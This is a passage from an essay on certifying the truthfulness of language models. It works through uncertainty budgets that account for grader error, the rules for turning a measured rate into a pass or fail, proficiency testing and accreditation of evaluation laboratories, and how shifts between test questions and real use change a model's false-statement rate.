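*u*(*q*) = √(2 × 0.042 × 0.958 / 2,000) = 0.63 points

upper bound = 4.20% + 1.04% = 5.24%

The model now fails, but the laboratory has still assumed that the grader is always right. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes automated grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. Researchers seldom check this grading, however. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. In 91% of them, an automated grader decided which answers were correct, and only 23% of those papers compared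 the grader's decisions with people's.

Suppose that this laboratory has made the comparison. Its grader catches 90% of false answers (the detection rate, *s*) and wrongly flags 1% of true ones (the false-alarm rate, *f*). If the true false-statement rate is *p*, the grader should flag

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

of the answers. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.042 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 3.60%

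So about 72 of the 2,000 answers were really false. The grader caught 65 of them and also flagged 19 true answers, which makes 84. The estimate falls because the grader made more false alarms than misses. Dividing by 0.89 also increases the standard uncertainty, from 0.63 to 0.71 points:

upper bound = 3.60% + 1.645 × 0.71% = 4.77%

The model passes again. However, the grader's two rates are estimates too, and they come from checking it on 200 false answers and 500 true ones:

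*u*(*s*) = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 2.12 points

*u*(*f*) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500) = 0.44 points

Adding them to the budget gives

*u*(*p*) = √(*u*(*q*)² + *p*²*u*(*s*)² + (1 − *p*)²*u*(*f*)²) / (*s* − *f*) = 0.86 points

upper bound = 3.60% + 1.42% = 5.02%

The model fails by 0.02 percentage points. The full budget below gives uncertainties in percentage points and omits the signs of the coefficients.

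| Source | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions, if independent | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Extra from questions on the same topic | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Grader's false-alarm rate | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 31% |
| Grader's detection rate | 2.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Combined | | | 0.86 | 100% |

The laboratory knows the detection rate much less precisely than the false-alarm rate, but this hardly matters because so few answers are false. The false-alarm rate matters more because it applies to the 96% of answers that are true. If the laboratory had checked the grader on 550 true answers instead of 500 and found the same rate, the upper bound would have been just under 5%. Asking more questions would not remove the uncertainty about the grader, which would add 0.8 points to the upper bound even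 with an unlimited number of questions.

One more mistake by the grader could also have changed the final result. A false-alarm rate of 1% on 500 answers means the grader made five mistakes. If it had made six, the laboratory would have subtracted more false alarms, the bound would have been 4.85%, and the model would have passed. A developer could fairly complain that its certificate depended on a single mistake by somebody else's grader.

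It would be better for people to check the 84 flagged answers. If they confirmed 65 as false, the laboratory would no longer need the false-alarm rate. It would only have to allow for the falsehoods that the grader missed, by dividing the confirmed rate of 3.25% by 0.90. The estimate would still be 3.6%, but the upper bound would fall to about 4.65%, and the model would pass fairly comfortably. The check would add only 84 judgements to the 700 that the laboratory needed to test the grader.

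Without that check, other decision rules give different verdicts on the same result. Simple acceptance on its own would pass the model. But if the rule also required *U* to be less than a third of the limit, the test would be too imprecise to count, since *U* is 1.73 points and a third of the 5% limit is 1.67 points. ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of *U*, this model would get a conditional pass, because its result is within the limit but inside the guard band. That describes the evidence accurately, but I expect companies would drop the word "conditional" from their advertising. A scheme for the general public probably needs a plain pass or fail, with the result and its uncertainty alongside.

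When a result is borderline, the certifier may also want to test again. *Statistical methods*, an ISO standard on pass-or-fail decisions, provides for a two-stage assessment, in which a second round of testing reduces the risk of a wrong decision. The certifier has to plan both stages in advance. If developers could retake the test freely, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would have a 5% chance of passing each time and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

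### Why rare falsehoods need large tests

For some uses, 5% is far too high, and a standard might allow only one false answer in a thousand. The formula for sampling error is unreliable at such low rates. If a model gives no false answers to 3,000 questions, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, as if the laboratory had proved that the model never gives a false answer.

The laboratory can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result implausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false answers to *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

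*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model gives no false answers on a test of 3,000 questions, the upper bound on its rate of false answers is 0.1%. With 300 questions the bound is about 1%, and a bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 questions. One false answer in 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16%, so a model that makes one mistake needs a test of about 4,700 questions to meet a limit of 0.1%.

Such a test is also hard on developers, because a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a falsehood. Passing most models of this quality would require a much longer test that allowed a few falsehoods.

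If groups of related questions double the variance, 3,000 questions give only about as much information as 1,500 independent ones, and finding no falsehoods shows only that the rate is below 0.2%. The grader is a bigger problem, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would flag about 30 of the 3,000 answers even if all of them were true. Subtracting the expected false alarms would be useless, because the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is more than four times the limit. People would have to check every flagged answer, and the laboratory would still have to allow for falsehoods that the grader missed.

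### The test questions and the questions they stand for

A false-statement rate can describe the 2,000 questions in the test or the much larger set of questions they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for accuracy. The report, published in February by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in that set.

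The two have different uncertainties. Suppose that the laboratory asks each of *n* questions *K* times. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and *W* the variance within a question, which arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For the wider set of questions,

*u*² = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nK*)

For the fixed set, the first term disappears because the laboratory knows which questions are in it. If a model always gave the same answers, *W* would be zero, and the laboratory would know the model's rate on the 2,000 questions exactly, apart from grading errors. It would still be unsure of the model's rate on the wider set, and asking the same questions again would not reduce that uncertainty.

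A certificate has to concern the wider set of questions, because buyers need the model to answer questions other than the laboratory's. The worked example already covers the wider set, because *B* + *W* equals *q*(1 − *q*), the quantity in the sampling formula, when the laboratory asks each question once. The wider set contains only questions similar to those in the test, and whether users ask similar questions is a separate matter.

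Keller and colleagues recommend estimating these variances with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other fields have used for a long time but AI evaluators seldom do. In a simple version, the odds that a model answers question *j* correctly depend on the model's ability, *a*, and the question's difficulty, *d*ⱼ:

log(odds of a correct answer) = *a* − *d*ⱼ

The analyst treats the difficulties as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread along with the model's ability. Results from many models help to show which questions are hard, which makes the same data more informative. An evaluator could also add a term for each topic to measure the effect of related questions, instead of guessing that it doubles the variance.

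Keller and colleagues used a mixed model, a kind of statistical model, to estimate the accuracy of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares this method on GPQA-Diamond with the usual one, a simple average with the sampling formula. The usual method's intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions. They were valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of possible questions, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals and similar estimates. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a benchmark ranking can be sound without showing which models would do better on new questions.

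Tasks with similar average scores can also have different variances. Some of the models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other with logical fallacies. On the penguin task, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more between questions than on the fallacy task. An evaluator should therefore add questions to measure performance on the penguin task more precisely, while repeating questions would improve precision relatively more on the fallacy task.

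Mixed models need more assumptions than a simple average, although analysts can check some of them. A laboratory that could choose its statistical method after seeing the results could turn some fails into passes by picking a method that gives a narrower interval, and therefore a narrower guard band. The certification scheme should fix the method in advance, along with the decision rule.

### Measuring a yes-or-no property

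The mathematics of measurement uncertainty developed around quantities such as length and mass, but "true" is not a quantity. Metrologists, who study measurement, call a property like this nominal, meaning that it sorts things into categories with no natural order, as blood groups do. Blood groups A and B have no average and no distance between them, so the standard deviation has no obvious equivalent for nominal properties.

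For this reason, the main reference works offer little help. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statement in the current international vocabulary of metrology that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". The vocabulary uses the word "examination" for nominal properties but does not define it. Bilson and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, report that metrologists disagree about whether they need a separate word. The committee responsible for the vocabulary has been discussing a chapter on nominal properties for the next edition. ISO/IEC put a draft of that edition to a ballot in April 2026 but has not yet published it.

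Bilson and colleagues propose giving a probability for each category in place of a single verdict. A grader would report, for example, that an answer is false with a probability of 90%. Several formulas can then turn the probabilities into one figure for uncertainty, from zero for complete certainty to one when every category is equally likely. A common choice is the information entropy, which for two categories is

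*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For a probability of 90%, this gives 0.47. With only two categories, Wilcox's variation ratio, another candidate, is 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the more likely category, and gives 0.2. The probability itself then contains all the information in either figure and is easier to understand, so the people running a truthfulness scheme have little reason to wait for metrologists to choose between the two.

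But the probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, and a grader can be wrong for many reasons. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in automated classification, including mistakes in the training data, the choice of model, and too little information to determine the category. For example, a grader that sees only an answer and a reference answer may be unable to tell whether two differently worded descriptions of an illness mean the same thing.

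Accredited laboratories already have a practical way to handle such judgements. UKAS gives the example of an inspector who classifies the fading of a cloth as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. UKAS considers an uncertainty for "moderate" meaningless, but the laboratory can state how often the inspector misclassifies reference samples, and the example report gives a rate below 0.5%. The grader's detection and false-alarm rates are the same kind of evidence. Although each verdict of true or false is nominal, the share of false answers is a quantity, and the laboratory can calculate the uncertainty of that share from the grader's rates without settling what uncertainty means for a single verdict.

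### Precise figures for a vague quantity

If people do not agree on what counts as a false answer, the decimal places in an upper bound of 5.02% are misleading, because they imply that the laboratory knows exactly what it is measuring. A certificate with a careful uncertainty statement may then mislead more than one without, because it looks more scientific.

JCGM 106 supports this objection up to a point, because it applies only to a property defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value". Metrologists call the doubt that a loose definition creates "definitional uncertainty". JCGM, the joint committee behind the guide and the vocabulary, describes it as the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice when measuring a given quantity, so better instruments or more questions cannot reduce it.

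Uncertainty about what counts as a false answer could easily be the largest item in the uncertainty budget. Suppose that 20 of the 84 flagged answers gave a rounded figure, or a fact that was correct until last month. If the laboratory counted them as true and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the estimate would fall from 3.6% to 2.5%, a larger change than any other item in the budget produces. The model would then pass comfortably.

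The sensible response is to write a more detailed definition, with rules for rounding, dates and partly correct answers, and to leave out questions that remain ambiguous. How well people agree when they apply the rules shows how much doubt is left. In a check by Ilia and Aziz, two people judged a model's answers to ordinary trivia questions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On questions chosen for their ambiguity, the figure was 0.75. Some of this disagreement will be due to carelessness, but the drop suggests that some is due to unclear questions.

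A laboratory could have two teams separately apply the written rules to the same answers, and include the difference between their results in its uncertainty budget. On a disputed subject such as the effects of the minimum wage, this difference might exceed any reasonable guard band, which is another reason to limit the certificate to settled questions. The objection is therefore strong when the stated uncertainty includes only sampling error, as in the first of the four calculations, but much weaker when the laboratory has also measured how far its judges disagree.

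## How laboratories prove their competence, and whether AI evaluators could

The calculations for the model with 84 flagged answers assume that the laboratory tested the right version of the model, used the grader it had checked and did not throw away a bad run. Buyers can't see whether it did these things. The third condition for an informative certificate is therefore that the evaluator is competent. For laboratories that test physical products, an accreditation body judges competence against ISO/IEC 17025.

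### What an assessor looks at

An accreditation assessor reads the laboratory's procedures and watches staff perform a test. The assessor also picks some finished reports and follows each back through the records to the original readings. An editorial in *The International Journal of Conformity Assessment* (2026), which an American accreditation body publishes, lists measurement uncertainty, traceability and the validity of results among the standard's requirements. Most of what the assessor examines has an equivalent in a laboratory that tests language models.

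| What the assessor examines | Smoke alarm laboratory | Language model laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A published procedure that the laboratory has shown it can carry out | Fixed prompts and settings, with evidence that small changes to them hardly affect the result |
| Equipment | A smoke tunnel with calibrated sensors | A checked answer key and a version-locked grader with known error rates |
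| Staff | Technicians whom the laboratory has trained and observed | Engineers who run the test and subject experts who check the grading |
| Records | Sensor readings, dates and sample numbers | Every question, answer and verdict, with the versions of the model, grader and code |
| Scope | Named clauses of EN 14604 | For example, short factual questions in English about medicines, without web search |

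To validate a method, a laboratory has to show that the result doesn't depend on details that nobody thought to specify, which it can do by deliberately changing them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports several such experiments by government institutes on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. South Korea's institute tried eleven values of a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on how safely it behaved. But in separate hacking exercises, higher temperatures made one model perform worse and had no effect on another. A laboratory therefore can't assume that settings validated on one model will suit another.

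The laboratory also has to choose its prompts without fitting them to the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. Much of its advice is about getting the best performance out of a model, which a truthfulness laboratory needs less because users mostly get the model with its ordinary settings.

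The connection to the model is the least familiar piece of equipment. Two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. The network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary, partly because the provider processes requests in batches.

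The laboratory should keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. The network also recommends labelling each run as a trial, a development run or a final test, which would make it harder for a laboratory to run the test five times and report the best result. In the same journal, a reader raised related concerns about an earlier article that had tested how well chatbots interpret ISO/IEC 17025. The reader objected that the article's author had built one of the chatbots and had given too little detail about the questions for anyone to repeat the test. The author accepted both points.

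For a scope that includes changing questions, the network suggests numbering test versions like software, with the first digit changing for a significant change in design and the later digits for smaller changes. An accreditation body could let a laboratory make the smaller changes by itself and reassess it when the first digit changes. A laboratory that replaced all its questions but kept the design would still have to show that the old and new sets gave similar results for the same models.

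Accreditation bodies already have some experience with laboratories whose tools are software. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) describes an accredited laboratory in Tunisia that uses frequently updated programs and reports its results as pass, fail or inconclusive. An assessment found that its documents did not always show their revision and that it had no plan for joining comparisons with other laboratories. It also checked its results with a statistic meant for numerical measurements. In one project, clearer decision rules and better evidence turned 37 inconclusive results into passes. Good records should have this effect, but the study covered only one laboratory, so nobody knows whether another would have passed the same 37.

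### When the measuring instrument changes

A kitchen scale that reads two grams heavier every year gives different readings for the same amount of flour. Laboratories call this instrument drift and have three standard remedies. A check standard is a stable item, such as a steel weight, that the laboratory measures repeatedly. The laboratory plots the results on a control chart, which has a centre line at the average of the early results and action limits, usually three standard deviations on either side. If a result falls outside the limits, the laboratory stops testing and looks for the cause. The recalibration interval is the longest the laboratory may use the instrument before comparing it with a better reference.

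The grader in the worked example caught 90% of false answers and wrongly flagged 1% of true ones. Suppose that its supplier updates it and it now flags 3% of true answers. The model's real false-statement rate is still 3.6%, but the grader flags

0.90 × 3.6% + 0.03 × 96.4% = 6.13%

of its answers. If the laboratory corrects for grader error with the old rates, it reports

(6.13% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 5.8%

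and a model that has not changed at all appears to break the 5% limit.

The laboratory already has a check standard for the grader in the 200 false and 500 true answers that it used to measure the error rates. It can run the grader on them before every test. Suppose that in ten early runs the grader wrongly flagged five true answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The upper action limit is then 5 + 3 × 0.8 = 7.4, so the laboratory would stop testing if the grader wrongly flagged eight or more. The updated grader would wrongly flag about 15. The limit can be this tight because the stored answers never change, so an unchanged grader's count varies only through its own randomness.

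Locking the grader's version avoids the problem until the supplier retires that version. The laboratory could instead download a grader and run it on its own computers indefinitely, although the network warns that evaluators who host models themselves run a particular risk of accidentally degrading them. If the laboratory has to change graders, it can run the old and new ones on the same answers for a while, much as it would compare an old reference weight with its replacement.

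Even a locked grader can become less accurate. The laboratory measured the grader's error rates on answers from last year's models, and a newer model may word its mistakes more persuasively. Retesting the grader on the stored answers would not reveal this, so people also need to check a fresh sample of answers in every test.

An answer key can go out of date when the facts change. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, 50 years after T. S. Eliot's death, so an answer key that correctly called it copyrighted there in December 2015 would have been wrong a month later.

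If 0.5% of the entries in an answer key go out of date each month, about 3% are wrong after six months, which uses up most of a 5% limit. To keep this error to half a percentage point, the laboratory would have to recheck the key every month. It could save work by setting a different interval for each kind of fact, since melting points need checking far less often than the names of government ministers. It could also put dates in the questions, such as "Who was prime minister on 1 June 2026?", so that the answers don't change.

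As a check standard for the whole procedure, the laboratory could keep a downloaded model and test it alongside each new one. The downloaded model stays the same, so a change in its score would point to the questions, the answer key, the grader or the software. But unlike a steel weight, a frozen model becomes less truthful with age, because it knows nothing about recent events. It would be a stable reference only for dated questions and facts that don't change. (Changes in the model under test are a separate problem, product drift.)

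### Five laboratories and one model

A laboratory can follow its procedures perfectly and still get the wrong result every time. Proficiency testing is designed to reveal this. An organiser, working to the standard ISO/IEC 17043, sends the same item to several laboratories and gives each a score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value (the best available value for the item), and *σ* is the standard deviation the organiser expects among competent laboratories. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

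Suppose five laboratories measure the false-statement rate of the same version of a model. The organiser takes the median, 3.8%, as the assigned value and sets *σ* at 0.8 percentage points, close to the uncertainty in the worked example.

| Laboratory | Reported rate | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8% | 0.00 |
| B | 3.4% | −0.50 |
| C | 6.4% | 3.25 |
| D | 3.6% | −0.25 |
| E | 4.1% | 0.38 |

Laboratory C has to investigate. If the organiser had used the mean and standard deviation of the five results, C would have scored only 1.75, because its own result raises both, and it would not have had to investigate. No laboratory could ever fail under that rule, because no result out of five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A median of only five results is also uncertain, but allowing for this reduces C's score only to about 3.1.

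Laboratory C may have failed to correct for its grader's false alarms, or it may be the only laboratory that is right. If the other four use the same commercial grader, they may all miss the same falsehoods, and their agreement would make a wrong result look reliable. The organiser can guard against this by sending out recorded answers that it already knows to be true or false. If it mixes 40 false answers with 960 that experts have confirmed as true, the assigned value is 4% whatever the laboratories report. This tests only the grading, so the organiser would also need a round in which laboratories question a live model.

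NIST might be able to organise such tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation would grade models with exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks. The programme tests models, not laboratories, but NIST could also send laboratories questions that nobody else has seen.

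### What happened when institutes tested the same model

The closest published equivalent to a proficiency test of AI evaluators is probably a pilot from late 2024, in which institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five percentage points.

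The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes: how their software extracted the final answer from each reply, and their limits on reply length. Singapore's result then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US, although the model had not become better at mathematics. A laboratory working alone might easily have published the 89.9% figure with a carefully calculated uncertainty.

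The corrected results look close, but there is a stricter way to compare them. When two laboratories report uncertainties, the usual statistic is the normalised error (the one that the Tunisian laboratory was using for its passes and fails):

*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the expanded uncertainties. Results agree if *E*ₙ is between −1 and 1. The UK gave its result as ±0.6 points and the US as ±0.5. Those figures match one standard uncertainty for a test with GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so the expanded uncertainties are 1.2 and 1.0:

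*E*ₙ = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.02

This is just outside the limit. Both institutes presumably asked the same questions, so the gap probably comes from a remaining difference in method.

The pilot's other comparison is more relevant to truthfulness. It used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so a model that answers them anyway is making something up. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute had the model reason first, spent time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. An F1 score is not a false-statement rate, but if the choice of prompt can move a result by nine points without any laboratory making a mistake, a developer could get a certificate by finding the laboratory with the most helpful prompt.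 The truthfulness standard would therefore have to specify the prompt.

Two later joint exercises are more informative about graders. Vij and colleagues compared an automated grader with human judges on the safety of two models' replies in ten languages. The grader and the judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The grader often accepted harmful replies because they opened with a warning. A truthfulness grader could similarly accept a false answer because it opens with a caveat. In the later tests of agents, Seah and colleagues found disagreement of 15–36% for one grader and 23–41% for another, depending on the language. A laboratory would therefore have to measure its grader's error rates separately for each language in its scope.

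The human judges were also inconsistent. Some changed their verdicts when they read the same reply again. In the agent tests, some judges forced a pass or fail on cases that others marked as impossible to assess. A laboratory calibrates its grader against these judges, so an assessor should ask how well they agree with one another.

### How far the methods are settled

NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging. The comment period ended in March, and the draft still appears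 to be the latest version. In November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much AI helps people carry out a task.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to NIST by researchers at Princeton University, argues that evaluators should have to run each task several times. NIST's draft treats repetition mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In the Princeton group's tests of 14 models, agents often succeeded at a task and then failed it under identical conditions. Seah and colleagues saw the same in their hacking exercises, where the two models had mixed results on 49% and 57% of one set of 79 tasks. For truthfulness, two models can have the same rate of false statements even if one is always wrong about drug doses and the other is occasionally wrong about every subject. A certifier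 could exclude drug doses from the first model's certificate, but excluding a subject wouldn't solve the second model's problem.

The international network finished its own guide in July. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as the network's first. The guide covers existing evaluations, but not how to build new ones or interpret results. It also excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need specialist knowledge, uplift studies, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way).

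Several of these omissions matter for a truthfulness certificate. The laboratory would need new questions, because developers may have trained their models on public ones, and it would have to turn the result into a pass or fail. Propensity also partly determines whether a model guesses or admits that it doesn't know. An accreditation assessor could use the guide to check how a laboratory runs a test and keeps its logs, but would need a separate standard to judge whether the test measures truthfulness. The network plans to work on agents next.

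Its members do agree on some principles, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and stated uncertainties, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February. At that time, they had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be or how to test whole AI systems rather than just models. The second question affects most chatbots, because a model with web search and a company's instructions may answer quite differently from the same model alone.

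### Whether to accredit now or wait

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) wrote that no standards existed for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI, and proposed a European taskforce to develop them. The situation has improved since then, but some still think accreditation is premature. An assessor can check that a laboratory follows its method, but if the method is poor, accreditation gives it official approval and makes it harder to replace. Buyers will also assume that two accredited laboratories would get similar results, but three government institutes got dissimilar results on SQuAD2.0.

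The argument for starting now is that accreditation would help to settle the methods. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories may use their own methods if they validate them, and they are expected to compare their results with those of other laboratories. The 2024 pilot took about two months and exposed a fault that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Companies are already selling AI assurance, which includes testing and auditing. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 520 of them in the UK, valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and estimated that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. If accreditation waits until the methods are settled, customers will have to judge these companies' competence for themselves in the meantime.

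The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports on a July workshop where the Commission's AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators of systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need expertise in the subject and in testing, and freedom from the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations gave positive feedback but raised some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. Such scoring can begin before the test methods are settled. A truthfulness scheme would need more than these scores, because a certificate with a 5% limit implies that two good evaluators would get the same number.

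Proficiency testing should come first, because laboratories need to agree only on what to test, not how. If their results differ widely, no method is ready for accreditation. If several laboratories follow one written procedure and their results agree to within, say, half a percentage point, an accreditation body could reasonably accredit them for that procedure, limited to short questions with settled answers in one language. Accreditation for "testing truthfulness" in general would have a far broader scope than BSI's accreditation for cricket helmets.

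## Whether test results hold in real use

A competent laboratory might establish that a model answers 4.1% of the test questions falsely, but users ask other questions. The fourth condition for an informative certificate is therefore that the test represents real use. Physical products have the same problem. Smoke alarms, for example, are tested in smoke tunnels but installed in hallways, where conditions are never quite the same. Product standards deal with this mostly by limiting the conditions in which a certificate applies.

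### Conditions of use

Buyers can rely on a certificate only for the conditions of use it covers. If a ladder bends under more than the maximum load on its label, the test was still correct, because the certificate never covered that load. The molten metal test for industrial safety helmets is optional, so a helmet can have a valid certificate and still be unsuitable for a foundry.

Certifying a product for stated conditions works because users can usually tell whether those conditions hold. A foundry worker, for example, can see the molten metal. Some products can also detect when they are outside their conditions. A self-driving car that encounters something unfamiliar can warn the driver and hand over control. Engineers call the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive its "operational design domain", and *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk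 AI Based Systems* builds a method for certifying AI systems on the same idea.

For a chatbot, the conditions could cover the subject, the language, the length of the conversation, whether the model can search the web, and who the user is. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, contrast a car's navigation system, whose user can judge whether a road is passable, with a mushroom identification app, whose users may eat whatever it labels edible. An error rate that is a nuisance in a navigation system could be fatal for users of the mushroom app.

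Chatbot users may not notice when their questions fall outside the certified scope. Someone who asks how long to cook mussels may then ask whether she can eat them while pregnant, which is a medical question. The developer probably advertises the chatbot for both cooking and medicine. Stating the limits in the small print would have little effect, so the software would have to recognise questions outside the scope and tell the user.

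An Austrian certification scheme already has a similar requirement. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* that developers must define the abnormal inputs their system might meet, test whether it detects samples of each kind, and provide a fallback for when it detects one. A chatbot's detector would also make errors. If it missed one medical question in ten, the users who asked the missed questions would get uncertified answers without a warning.

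### One model, two rates

Suppose that the laboratory's questions fall into three subjects, and that users ask about the same subjects in different proportions.

| Subject | False answers | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2% | 70% | 30% |
| Medicine | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| Recent events | 15% | 10% | 40% |

The overall rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by how often each subject comes up:

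test: 0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 6% + 0.10 × 15% = 4.1%

use: 0.30 × 2% + 0.30 × 6% + 0.40 × 15% = 8.4%

The rate doubles because of distribution shift, a difference between the questions in the test and the questions in use. The model is the same in both lines, and the laboratory has made no mistake. With a limit of 5%, the model passes on the test's mix of subjects (ignoring sampling error) and clearly fails on the users' mix. If general and medical questions keep the same ratio to each other as in the test, the rate exceeds 5% once recent events make up more than about 17% of questions, which a big news story could cause in a day.

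There is also no neutral mix of questions that the laboratory could have used instead. With equal numbers of questions on each subject, the same model would have a rate of 7.7%. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and the rest red. On a simple random sample of parts, the system can reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, the system must get at least 60% of the red parts right to reach 80% accuracy. Equal numbers protect the owner of a red part but give a misleading average for a factory that paints nearly everything blue. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the tester chose the sample.

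### What a rate for each subject repairs

The simplest fix is to publish the three rates separately. A newspaper that uses the model for recent events can then see that its relevant rate is 15%, and a company with its own mix of questions can work out its own average. If the public's mix changes, the certifier can recalculate the overall rate without a new test.

A stricter standard would apply the 5% limit to each subject. This model would then get a certificate for general knowledge only. A model that met the limit in all three subjects would still meet it however the mix of subjects changed. Schweighofer and colleagues similarly say of monitoring that a change in the proportions of different groups is harmless if the system still meets its minimum requirement in every group.

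Separate verdicts have a statistical cost, however. Suppose that a certifier tests 20 subjects with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, and that the model's true rate is exactly at the limit in all of them. The chance of at least one wrong pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and a developer would be free to advertise whichever subject it was. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each subject then gets a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass, and the guard band grows from 1.645 standard uncertainties to about 2.8. If the model had to pass in every subject to get any certificate at all, the correction would be unnecessary, because one lucky pass would not be enough.

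Results for a list of subjects don't cover subjects missing from the list. If a tenth of real questions concern a subject the laboratory never tested, such as boat engines, and the rest follow the users' mix above, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.6%. The rate for each subject is also an average. A rate of 6% for medicine might combine 1% for common painkillers with 30% for rare diseases, and patients with rare diseases have more reason to ask.

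Real use also differs from testing in ways that affect every subject. A test usually asks a neutral question once, but a user might write, "Smoke alarms last 20 years, so mine is fine until 2040, isn't it?" The model has to contradict the user to give a true answer. The same user may return to the point ten messages later, or write in Finnish. With 20 subjects, ten languages, three conversation lengths and two question styles, there are 1,200 combinations, and testing each with 2,000 questions would take 2.4 million questions. The laboratory could measure each factor separately and assume that the effects add up, but a model might be reliable on medicine in English and on cookery in Finnish and still be poor on medicine in Finnish.

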